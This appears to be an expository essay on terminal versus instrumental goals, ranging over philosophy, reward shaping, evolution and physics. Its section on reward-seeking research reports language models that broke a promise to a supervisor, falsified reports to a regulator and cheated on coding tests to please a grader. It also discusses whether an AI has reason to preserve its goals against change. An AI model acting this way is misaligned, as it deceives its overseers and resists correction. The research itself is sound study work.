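The gap matters less in a decision calculation. Suppose Rudolph would pay to keep the ring even if losing it would have no effect on his marriage or anything else he cares about. His utility function must then give a higher number to outcomes where he has the ring. The ring is a terminal value in the calculation, though the numbers don't show that he cares about it because of his marriage.

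### Parts of a valued whole

*Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) adds the question of whether we are ultimately concerned with a thing itself or with something larger that it contributes to. For example, a pianist has to play each bar of a sonata to play the whole sonata, but might have no wish to hear one bar alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) notes that philosophers often count anything that helps to bring about an end as a means, so playing one bar of a sonata is a means to playing the whole sonata. Moore thought that this usage hid an important difference between a means and a part. In his view, we need a means only because of the laws of nature, and under different laws we might get exactly the same good without it. But if we remove a part, what remains is no longer the thing we valued.

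The part need not have any value of its own, however. Moore compares the opposite view to thinking that because there are two stones, each stone is two. His example of a valuable whole is the awareness of a beautiful object, which he thought was very good, although the object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and being aware of something dull may also have little value. For example, the unseen object might be worth 1, the awareness of something dull 0, and the awareness of the beautiful object 10, which is more than the sum of the other two.

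Even when a whole is worth the sum of some of its parts, adding up all its parts can count the same value more than once. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on intrinsic value, three independent goods are worth 10, 20 and 30, so together they are worth 60. But each pair of goods is also a part of the whole, and including the pairs, which are worth 30, 40 and 50, would raise the total to 180. This is the same mistake as adding up the steps of the chocolate trip, but with parts instead of causes. To avoid it, we have to decide which parts are basic, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

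### Ends that change on the way

The American philosopher John Dewey objected to fixed ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought it was a mistake to look for a timeless list of things worth pursuing for their own sake, because the world keeps changing, the solution to one problem becomes the source of another, and an end in one context is a means in another. People also revise their ends when they learn what the means involve. A student who has always wanted to be a surgeon may give up the idea on learning how long the training takes, and it seems artificial to insist that the student only ever wanted to be a surgeon as a means to something else.

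The decision calculation can account for this without any change in terminal values. The student might value being a surgeon at 10 and the years of exhausting training at −12. Learning about the training changes what the student predicts the choice would lead to, but not how much the student values being a surgeon or dislikes exhausting training.

In other cases, a value is terminal only within a smaller task. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek describe a student who studies to qualify for a job. Getting the job is the terminal value if we look only at the studying, though the job may serve some further purpose. They say that in discussions of future AI, "terminal" usually refers only to values at the top of the whole hierarchy.

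An agent's terminal values sometimes change. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of people who decide to have a child. They may expect to value the child for its own sake one day, even if they don't particularly value their future child now or like children in general. He thinks agents usually have a reason to protect their final goals, because a later self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. This reason doesn't apply to subgoals, which a sensible agent will revise whenever it learns something relevant. He also thinks an agent can sometimes have reason to change its final goals. For example, it might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others will trust it.

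Dewey's objection is therefore a good one against a permanent list of ends, but we can still distinguish ends from means at a particular time. We even need the distinction to describe how the parents come to value something for its own sake when they didn't value it that way before.

Another philosopher, Monroe Beardsley, went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He claimed that we could never know that something had intrinsic value, so the concept could play no role in our reasoning. The encyclopedia replies that something might have intrinsic value even if we couldn't know that it did.

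### What an agent values and what is valuable

People can value the wrong things, or value things in the wrong way. Langton mentions a miser who values money for its own sake, although it is only useful, and a child who values a worthless old teddy bear in the same way. People can also fail to value something useful, as they did with penicillin for thousands of years because they didn't know enough about it. Whether something deserves to be valued for its own sake is an ethical question, separate from the psychological question of whether an agent values it that way.

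The encyclopedia's article on instrumental rationality describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. According to some theories, what people have reason to do depends on what they want, so he has a reason to press the button. According to others, it depends on what is actually worth achieving, so he presumably has none. But both sides can agree on what he wants and what he is likely to do.

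Bostrom uses "final goal" in the psychological sense. He imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi forever. His *orthogonality thesis* is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis depends on the psychological sense, because if only worthwhile ends could be final goals, an AI that wanted only something worthless would have no final goal.

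By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he never cares about. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man could still be excellent at planning.

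People who believe in objective moral truths may reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover them and act on them. Bostrom answers that such truths might exist, and might even motivate anyone who fully understood them, but a brilliant planner might still not understand them. To refute him, they would have to show that planning that well requires moral understanding, not just that a fully rational being would have it.

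The thesis has small exceptions. A very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also points out that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a very intelligent AI the goal they intended.

### Whether a utility function marks any event as an end

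Expected utility theory sharply distinguishes the value of outcomes from the value of actions, but it is less clear that the theory distinguishes ends from means among the events within an outcome. In its most general form, a utility function assigns one number to each complete history. The history worth 8 includes the keys, the drive, the shop and the chocolate, and we can't tell from the number alone that the chocolate was the end and the rest were means.

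We can often work this out by comparing histories that differ in only one respect. If having the keys makes no difference when everything else stays the same, the keys have no terminal value. To test the chocolate and the drive, we can add a history in which a friend brings chocolate to the shopper's home, which is worth 10:

| | Chocolate | No chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 8 | −2 |
| No drive | 10 | 0 |

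Chocolate adds 10 and the drive subtracts 2, each regardless of the other. We can reasonably say that the shopper likes chocolate and dislikes driving, each for its own sake. This is close to Aristotle's test of whether we would choose something even if nothing resulted from it.

The method gives each event a single terminal value only if the event always contributes the same amount. Suppose the shopper loves eating chocolate on the drive home, so that the drive and the chocolate together are worth 13 instead of 8. Chocolate now adds 15 with a drive and 10 without one, while the drive adds 3 with chocolate and subtracts 2 without it. As with Moore's beautiful object, part of the value belongs to the combination. We can still say how good each history is, but chocolate no longer has a single terminal value.

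The comparison also needs detailed enough histories. If every history with chocolate also includes the pleasure of eating it, the 10 points could be for the chocolate, for the pleasure or partly for each. A history in which the shopper eats chocolate without enjoying it would help to settle this, if the utility function covers such a history. A further problem is whether anyone could discover the numbers by watching the shopper.

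Finally, whoever builds the model has to decide where the histories end. If they end when the shopper arrives at the supermarket, arriving seems to have a utility of 7. This 7 is the expected utility from the first calculation, and it falls to −2 when the radio reports the earthquake, although the shopper's tastes haven't changed. A number that changes in this way must include some instrumental value, even if it is labelled a utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't rule out this labelling, because it applies to whatever outcomes the agent compares.

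## Telling terminal from instrumental goals in a working agent

An investigator who can't look up an agent's utility function can still test whether the agent wants something only as a means, by making the thing useless as a means and seeing whether the agent keeps pursuing it. In the shopper example, the earthquake made the car keys useless in this way.

### Cutting the link

Suppose an agent can get from A to C in two moves through B or three moves through D. Reaching C is worth 10, but each move after the first reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. C is therefore worth 9 through B and 8.1 through D, so an agent that values only C goes to B, as does an agent that values only B.

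We then cut the link from B to C and let the agent know:

| | Agent that values only C | Agent that values only B |
|---|---|---|
| Link intact | Goes to B | Goes to B |
| Link cut | Goes to D | Goes to B |

We would learn less by just watching what the agent does next, without cutting anything. If it stops at B, it evidently doesn't want C, but if it goes on to C, it may have wanted both.

The cut can also reveal a mixture of goals, though not always. Suppose an agent values C at 10 and a first visit to B at 3. After the cut, it can still make a detour to B, walk back to A and take the other route, reaching C on the fifth move. C is then worth about 6.6, so the detour is worth about 9.6 in total and the agent still goes to B. If the visit is worth only 1, the detour is worth about 7.6 and the agent heads straight for D, as if it cared only about C. The test misses any terminal value of B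 below about 1.5 in this layout. To detect smaller values, we could offer the agent two equally long routes to C, only one of which passes through B.

An agent may also keep going to B for reasons other than valuing it for its own sake. It may not believe that the link is broken, or may expect someone to repair it. It may be acting from habit, which we could check by blocking the usual path to B and seeing whether it looks for another. Or B may lead to something else the agent wants. The test is therefore better at showing that B is a means to C than that B is an end.

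### Rewards that the test can't separate

Engineers who train agents by reward often add bonuses for progress, because an agent that gets nothing until it reaches C may take a long time to learn. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

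added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in the example. Suppose B has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0. Moving to B adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving B one move later subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5 and cancels the bonus, so the route through B is still worth 9.

The same cancellation happens on any path, because the agent gains a state's potential on arriving and loses it on leaving. After T moves, only the two ends of the path remain:

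total added = γ^T × Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the last state has a potential of 0, the total depends only on where the agent started, so it can't favour one route over another. This holds whichever moves are possible. If we cut the link from B to C, an agent that goes to B and stays there gets 4.5, then loses 0.5 on every later move. With discounting, those losses add up to 4.5, so staying at B is worth nothing and the agent goes to D, as it would without the added reward.

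This ambiguity differs from the one between B and C, because an agent that wants B and an agent that wants C choose differently once we cut the link. Agents with the original and the altered reward have the same best choices however we rearrange the links, so no experiment of this kind can identify a unique reward. Even so, B has no terminal value that we have overlooked, because the two rewards give whole histories from the same start the same values, apart from a constant, and only divide those values differently among the moves.

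The equivalence depends on the agent planning far enough ahead. An agent that considers only its next move would compare 4.5 for B with 0 for D and go to B even after the cut.

A bonus without the matching loss can change the best policy completely. Suppose the agent is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99, and gets 0.25 whenever it enters B. Going through B to C is worth about 10.2, but walking back and forth between A and B forever is worth about 12.6. The best policy therefore never reaches C, although the bonus is only a fortieth of the reward for reaching C. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy also construct a simple case where a reward function that slightly confuses instrumental goals with terminal ones has severe results. They point out that reward functions often contain this confusion, because people's beliefs about how to achieve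 their goals distort their statements of those goals.

### Means that look like ends

If nobody varies the links, a means can look at least as much like a goal as the end it serves. MacDermott and colleagues prove this for their measure, which scores how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. The theorem applies when some intermediate variables *screen off* the target from the agent's decision. This means that once we know the intermediate variables, the decision gives us no further information about the target. In that case:

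score for the target ≤ score for the intermediate variables

Each score uses whichever utility function over those variables best predicts the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an agent can go to B or stay away. Going to B leads to C 90% of the time, and staying away leads to C 10% of the time. If C is worth 10, going to B is worth 9 on average and staying away is worth 1. A utility function that assigns 9 to being at B and 1 to being elsewhere therefore predicts the same choices as one that assigns 10 to C, so the best utility function for B must predict the agent's choices at least as well as the one for C.

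An instrumental goal may score higher than the terminal goal it serves. If two doors both lead to food and an animal always uses the left one, its behaviour is no evidence that it wants food, because either door would have led to some. The animal scores 0 for food and 0.69 nats for the left door.

MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate goals *pseudo-terminal*. They conclude that investigators don't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness. If an agent is directed towards something next week, and tomorrow's state screens that outcome off from the agent's decision, the agent will look at least as directed towards tomorrow's state.

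The condition often fails, because an agent may want different means in different circumstances. Suppose that on half the days only the route through B is open, on the other half only the route through D is open, and the agent can see which. It always reaches C, so it scores the full 0.69 for C. It scores 0 for B, because no fixed preference about B predicts which days it will go there. Varying the link separates the end from the means, as in the cut-link test.

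We could restore the condition by including which route is open among the intermediate variables. The agent would then appear to want B on some days and D on others, and would score as highly for that goal as for C. But "reach C" is simpler and would still predict the agent's behaviour if we opened a third route.

### Strategies that harden into goals

These tests assume that an agent's goals divide into ends and means at the time of the test. Ngo thinks this distinction is confused, and compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll are so important to plants that they hardly change, and other genes have evolved in ways that help pass them on. We could call the chlorophyll genes "terminal" and make good predictions, but they are special only because they came early and many later genes depend on them.

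Ngo thinks human values develop similarly. People start with some values and find strategies for achieving them. These strategies become goals, which lead to further strategies. To describe the result, he thinks, we need to know which goals have power over which others and how easily each could be replaced, but we don't need to call any of them terminal.

Ngo contrasts this with a picture he associates with Bostrom, in which an agent first gathers resources and later uses them to pursue whatever it values. He thinks gathering resources also shapes the agent's values, since children start with vague values and develop them in directions that prove useful.

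We can test for this kind of power with a second experiment on the two routes. If making C worthless stops the agent from going to B, but closing B only sends it to C by way of D, then C has power over B. An agent that treats B purely as a means to C passes both this test and the cut-link test. The two descriptions differ on partly hardened goals. Someone might start a diary to improve their writing and, years later, be unwilling to give it up even after learning that it doesn't help. The cut-link test classifies the diary as an end, while Ngo's description also includes how it became one and how much influence the original aim still has.

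One reply to Ngo is that some goals are plainly terminal. People like the taste of chocolate and don't want to die, and neither desire depends on a belief about what it leads to. Someone who gives up chocolate for their health still likes the taste, so the instrumental reason outweighs the terminal goal without removing it.

Hardening also fails to explain some common cases. Many people work at a job for decades without coming to love it, and people sometimes love an activity the first time they try it. Strategies may still become goals, but these cases show that we need to distinguish which ones have.

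It is less clear whether instrumental goals inevitably harden into terminal ones. The argument that they do compares a new goal to a new employee, who always gains some influence over the company. But a route planner can work out a delivery van's next turn without acquiring a lasting goal of turning left. A company's founders would probably stop the staff from changing the company's aims if they could do so easily, and a more capable agent might similarly keep its means from becoming ends. Large plans may require semi-independent subgoals, but nobody in this debate has shown that.

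Wentworth and David Lorell distinguish terminal from instrumental goals by which side effects are acceptable in pursuing them. Someone who wants only to bake a chocolate cake doesn't care if the oven melts once the cake is done. But if they go out to buy cocoa for the cake, they have to avoid melting the oven or smashing the eggs in the process, because they still need both. Pursuing an instrumental goal therefore must not wreck the wider plan, a restriction that terminal goals lack.

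This suggests another test, which is to offer the agent a quicker way to B that stops B from leading to C. An agent that values only B would take it, while one that values only C would not. This restraint covers only what the agent's plan needs, so the baker has no reason to spare the neighbour's oven. An agent that has come to value a strategy for its own sake may lose the restraint altogether.

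### Whether having a goal is a reason to keep it

An agent whose goals can change might try to prevent this. Bostrom gives the standard argument that it should, which is that a later self with different goals would be less likely to achieve the present ones. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an exception. If a more powerful AI captured an AI that wanted paperclips and ordered it to start preserving ecosystems instead, obeying might lead to more paperclips than refusing.

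Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that, even in the normal case, instrumental reasoning does not require an agent to keep its goal. They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing ends for good reasons). The standard argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. But they say an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take a required means to a goal it has, because the abandoned goal no longer requires anything of it.

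A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* answers with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this but doesn't press the button. The critic argues that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is refusing a necessary means to it.

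Southan and his co-authors anticipated this "delay objection". They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure we will later lack the means to our ends, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself. They argue that Marian doesn't fail at her goal while she has it, because the failure comes only when the goal is gone. The critic replies that means-rationality concerns whether one takes the means, not whether one eventually fails, and that Marian neglects the means while she still has the goal.

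Another way to put the disagreement is to ask which values Marian should use to judge the second day. To put numbers on it, suppose a blue wall is worth 10 by her present values. If she loses the goal, she will want only to sit in the garden, and she will value that at 20:

| | Presses the button | Doesn't press it |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by her present values | 10 | 0 |
| Judged by the values she will have on the day | 10 | 20 |

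She should press the button under the first rule but not under the second. An agent following the second rule would generally want to give itself goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan says neither rule describes his argument. He claims only that abandoning a goal breaks no rule of means-rationality, not that the agent would gain by it.

Some philosophers hold a *wide-scope* view of instrumental rationality, which may help him. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes, an agent that isn't taking the necessary means to its end can become consistent by intending the means, dropping the end or ceasing to believe that the means is necessary. One objection is that these options don't seem equally rational, since giving up a belief just to escape the inconsistency looks worse than the other two. Even if dropping an end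 is acceptable, it is doubtful that Marian has dropped hers when she declines to press the button.

The critics are right about an agent whose goal is a utility function over whole histories. Its present function assigns low utility to any history with an unpainted wall, whatever the agent will want by then. But Southan uses "goal" in a weaker sense, to mean an end that an agent intends to bring about. An agent could have such an end without any settled way of judging futures in which the agent has changed, so the fact that it has a goal doesn't settle whether the critics are right about it.

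Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that an AI might protect its goals for reasons that go beyond instrumental rationality. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that instrumental rationality somewhat biases an agent towards choices that preserve its desires, even if we pick those desires at random.

The dispute also affects the cut-link test, which assumes that cutting the link doesn't change what the agent wants. If an agent responded to the cut by giving up on C, it might return to B only because it had nothing better to do, and we could mistake this for a terminal interest in B.

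### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to language models trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated *grader* scores a model's outputs and training reinforces the ones that score well. Such a model may do what its developers intend because they intend it, or because the grader rewards it. When the grader rewards what the developers intend, both motives produce the same behaviour. The test separates them by changing the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

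The researchers teach the model the grader's preference by training it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that describe the preference as a fact. They don't state the preference in the model's instructions because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognize a test. The documents describe only what people or graders prefer and never show a model acting on those preferences, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

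One new belief isn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotation marks in computer code may start using them because it infers that users like them too. The experiment therefore sets the grader against someone else:

1. The researchers make two copies of a model.
2. They train the first on documents in which the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones.
3. They train the second on documents with these preferences reversed.
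4. They give both copies the same tasks and count how often each uses double quotes.

The *grader gap* is the first copy's rate minus the second's. If the first copy used double quotes 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap.

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, applies this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in one capabilities training run that included no safety training. The researchers used three neutral features of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. They made 36 altered models from each saved version, one for each combination of feature, pair of parties (six in all) and direction (two per pair).

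Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, whichever party opposed the grader. The growth was clear on some tasks and small or uncertain on others. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which counts against the idea that later versions had just become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish the job without it. These are the rates at which the earliest and latest versions broke the promise:

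| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

In the terms of the cut-link test, honesty is B and the grader's approval is C. In the first column, the link between them is cut, and the late version mostly abandons honesty even though it has learned that the company's leadership demands honesty. Its honesty in the second column was therefore largely a means to approval. The results were similar on a second task, which involved falsifying reports to a regulator.

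The early version's results are harder to interpret, because both sets of documents made it break fewer promises than before the extra training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so many documents about honesty made honesty in general more salient to the model.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of another model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different party. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks it showed the version trained to please users slightly favouring the grader. They think this version had learned its role least well. They also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. On one style feature, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it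 rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. The extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the models didn't always recall those beliefs during a task. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and training extensively to get reliable results, so if someone found no gap in a new model, the method might have failed. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, an online discussion of the study, suggests the technique could also reveal flattery or secret loyalties, but the researchers have not explored this much.

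Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. The second motive depends on the model wanting to protect some other goal, which is what the timing problem is about. The study's measure counts both motives as reward-seeking, so it doesn't establish whether approval is itself an end for these models.

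In one transcript, a model reasons that it should side with users because that is what graders will reward. It might want the graders' approval for its own sake or only for protection or influence, and asking it would not settle which. A better test would be to convince a model that a grader is still scoring it but that the scores no longer affect its training or its future. A model that wanted approval for its own sake would keep seeking it, while one that wanted it only as a means to something else would have no reason to. It would be hard to make the model believe that the scores had no consequences without also making it doubt that anyone was scoring.

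## Evolution, markets and physical processes as optimizers

People often describe natural selection, markets and soap films as optimizing, although none of them has beliefs that an experimenter could change. Ferris and Wright write in *The Natural Order and Divine Law of Optimization* that "nature optimizes", giving examples that range from planets and proteins to firms in a free market. To assess such a claim, we need to know which quantity is supposed to improve and whether it does.

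### What natural selection increases

The *Price equation* divides any change in a population's average into two parts. In the version that Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, uses, z is any trait and w is an individual's relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population average:

change in average z = cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The covariance, cov(w, z), is the part due to selection, and it is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its average offspring, so the second part covers changes that arise in transmission, such as those from mutation.

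Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 20 cm tall and leave three. Their relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and the covariance between relative fitness and height is 2.5 cm. If the tall plants' offspring are 2 cm shorter than their parents, transmission subtracts 1.5 cm. The average height therefore rises by 1 cm, from 15 to 16.

Ronald Fisher's *fundamental theorem of natural selection* (1930) comes from using fitness itself as the trait. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative. In the field, the variance in relative fitness is 0.25. If the offspring inherit their parents' fertility and nothing else changes, the average number of offspring will rise by a quarter, from 2 to 2.5.

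Many biologists took Fisher's fundamental theorem to guarantee that a population's average fitness always rises. The geneticist Sewall Wright used it to describe populations climbing a hill of increasing fitness. Fisher objected, and *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (2011) quotes him denying that he had ever written about mean fitness. The theorem covers only the change due to selection, with everything else held fixed.

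Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, makes the difference precise for types that copy themselves exactly and whose fitness is their rate of growth:

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness + average change in each type's own fitness

If every type has a constant fitness, the last term is zero and mean fitness never falls. But a type's fitness often depends on which other types are around, and mutation can also reduce the mean. According to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), mean fitness is certain to rise only if mutations are very rare.

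### Selection that lowers average fitness

Suppose individuals meet at random in pairs and either cooperate or defect, depending on what they inherited. The payoffs, in units of fitness, are those of a *prisoner's dilemma*. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If a share p of the population cooperates, then:

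cooperator's fitness = 3p

defector's fitness = 5p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

mean fitness = 1 + 3p − p²

| Share who cooperate | Cooperator's fitness | Defector's fitness | Mean fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| 1% | 0.03 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

Defectors are always fitter than cooperators, by 1 + p. If everyone cooperates, mean fitness is 3, but a single defecting mutant is enough to start the decline. Selection then makes defection more common until almost everyone defects and mean fitness is close to 1.

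Fisher's theorem holds throughout. When half the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is about 0.56, so the part of the change in mean fitness that the theorem covers is about +0.56. But as cooperators become rarer, both types meet more defectors, which contributes about −1.31. Mean fitness therefore falls at a rate of 0.75.

Gardner discusses a similar case, in which selfishness spreads and everyone ends up worse off. He thinks it supports the idea that fitness is the purpose of adaptation, because we correctly predict that selfishness will spread if we assume that individuals act to maximize their own fitness. In his view, the case refutes the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. This is a good defence of fitness as a guide to the direction of change, but it means giving up the claim that selection makes the population fitter.

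When relatives interact, biologists have to replace personal fitness with *inclusive fitness*, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sibling can have three more, its inclusive fitness rises by 3 × ½ − 1 = 0.5, so selection can favour the sacrifice. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) defend inclusive fitness as the best general measure, but they say that treating organisms as if natural selection had designed them to maximize fitness is still an approximation.

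### Where evolution stops

In *Fitness maximization*, Birch distinguishes claims about where evolution stops from claims about which way it moves, and claims about a population's average fitness from claims about individuals. Combining these distinctions gives four claims, none of which implies any of the others.

His example is the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria, but two cause a serious disease. Suppose people with no copies have a fitness of 0.8, people with one have 1, and people with two die before having children. Mean fitness is highest, at about 0.83, when one in six copies of the gene is the sickle-cell version, and selection keeps the population there. Yet even at this maximum, only 28% of people are born with the best combination, a single sickle-cell copy, because parents can't control which copy they pass on.

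Sexual reproduction can cause worse problems when several genes interact, because a gene that helped a parent may harm a child who inherits it in a different combination. Birch cites a 1964 model by Moran in which selection alone lowers mean fitness, even though the fitness of each combination of genes stays constant. In other models, evolution stops where mean fitness is at a minimum.

In one defence of maximization, a population is like a streetcar. It makes temporary stops that depend on the details of its genetics, until a mutation lets it move on. At the final stop, every organism has the best strategy available given what the others are doing. Universal defection is one such final stop. Birch accepts this description but points out that a population may never reach a final stop, because the environment may change before the right mutation occurs. He therefore treats fitness maximization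 as a working assumption that has produced many good hypotheses, which biologists still have to check.

### Goals of evolution and goals of organisms

Saying that selection in the prisoner's dilemma "wants" defectors predicts nothing beyond what the payoffs already predict. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) says that Darwinism forces us to reject the idea that evolution is goal-directed, although the organisms it produces may well be. Wilson's *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, a review of Okasha's book of the same name, reports that the book makes the same distinction. It is often reasonable to treat a cactus as an agent that grows spines to survive, but treating natural selection itself as an agent tends to cause confusion.

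Okasha holds that even an organism counts as an agent only if it has *unity of purpose*, meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single goal, its fitness. Some traits don't meet this condition. In certain plants, genes in the mitochondria (which supply a cell's energy) prevent the plant from producing pollen. These genes are passed on only through seeds, so male sterility benefits them but not the plant. Wilson replies that human agency also survives considerable inner conflict, so unity must be a matter of degree, which makes it less clear when an organism has too little unity to count as an agent.

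Birch says that biologists who treat organisms as maximizing agents don't mean that the organisms literally reason about fitness. Okasha doubts even some more modest claims. He thinks that definitions of goal-directedness based on behaviour have failed to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, and that people may be projecting goals onto many biological processes. He thinks the most promising alternative is to require an inner state that represents the goal and helps to bring it about. Some animals would meet this condition, but natural selection would not, because nothing in it represents fitness.

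*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) proposes an easier first test, which is to imagine moving a thing to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it would keep itself going. Most organisms would, and so would a bee colony, since beekeepers routinely move whole hives. A gene or a kidney would not, because it works only in a particular position within something larger. Passing the test makes something a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron intend the test only for living things and the goals of survival and reproduction. It would be a poor general test, because Deep Blue can't maintain itself and would fail.

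### Adaptations and human drives

The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* explains this with taste buds. Sugar and fat were scarce for our ancestors, and those who liked them left more descendants. Today the same taste leads people to eat too much. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds were fitness-maximizers, people with too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

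Selection can only make mechanisms more common if they worked in the past, and can't adjust an organism to its current situation. Okasha gives the example of Portia spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey. Experiments showed that they follow a rule about horizontal lines in their field of view, which usually leads them to the prey. The spiders seem to plan the route, but they don't work out which one will reach the prey.

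A mechanism can also have a goal that differs from the reason it evolved. Some plankton move up and down during the day to stay in roughly constant light, as experimenters can show with artificial lamps. Okasha thinks the behaviour probably evolved because it helps them avoid predators. Staying in constant light is the goal of the behaviour, and avoiding predators is its function.

Human drives resemble this case. *Willpower, Human and Machine* says that evolution instilled hunger, while the person works out that there is cheese in the fridge. Hunger helped our ancestors to reproduce, which explains why people get hungry but not what they want food for. It therefore doesn't follow that eating is only a means to reproduction, or that reproduction is everybody's terminal value.

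The cut-link test supports this. People who use contraception know that it breaks the link between sex and offspring, but they still want sex. Artificial sweeteners break the link between sweetness and calories, and people still like sweet drinks. People therefore don't want sex or sweetness merely as a means to reproduction. They may still want them as a means to something else, such as pleasure, so the evolutionary origin of these desires doesn't show that they are terminal. Some people want children for their own sake, and this desire can be terminal even though selection favoured it.

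### Testing for steady improvement

In the prisoner's dilemma, selection does steadily increase one quantity, the share of defectors. With its sign reversed, this share is an example of a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state of a system a number that never rises as the system changes. A Lyapunov function is like Dovetail's ordering of states, with numbers attached. To exclude functions that give every state the same number, we also require the number to change whenever the system is neither at rest nor in its target set.

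Motion straight downhill always has a Lyapunov function. Suppose a point moves along a line with a velocity equal to minus the slope of f at its current position. Then:

rate of change of f = slope × velocity = −(slope)²

This is negative everywhere except where the slope is zero. If f is x² and the point is at x = 3, the slope is 6 and f is falling at a rate of 36.

A point that moves around a circle has no such function. Each full turn brings the point back to where it started, so any function of its position returns to its starting value and can't have steadily risen or fallen along the way. But if we add a slight inward pull, the point spirals towards the centre, and its distance from the centre becomes a Lyapunov function.

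Evolution can go in circles too, as in Yudkowsky's example of three gene variants that each beat one of the others. In the simplest model of this cycle, the variants nearly always differ in fitness, but mean fitness stays constant. Baez concludes that variance in fitness causes change but not necessarily progress.

Something can pass this test without being an optimizing system. A rock drifting through empty space passes because its position along its direction of travel always increases. But it has no target, and a sideways push permanently changes its course.

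We also have to choose the right quantity. When a ball rolls in a valley, friction steadily reduces its total energy, including the energy of motion, until it comes to rest. Without friction, it would roll back and forth forever. Ferris and Wright say that balls come to rest in valleys because they "seek a state of optimal potential energy", but a ball's potential energy rises again each time it passes the bottom and rolls up the other side.

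### Least action

Ferris and Wright also mention the *principle of least action*, which applies to planets, light and much else in physics. For a moving object, we choose a starting point, an end point and the times at which the object is at each. We then consider every conceivable path between them and calculate the *action* of each:

action = sum over time of (kinetic energy − potential energy)

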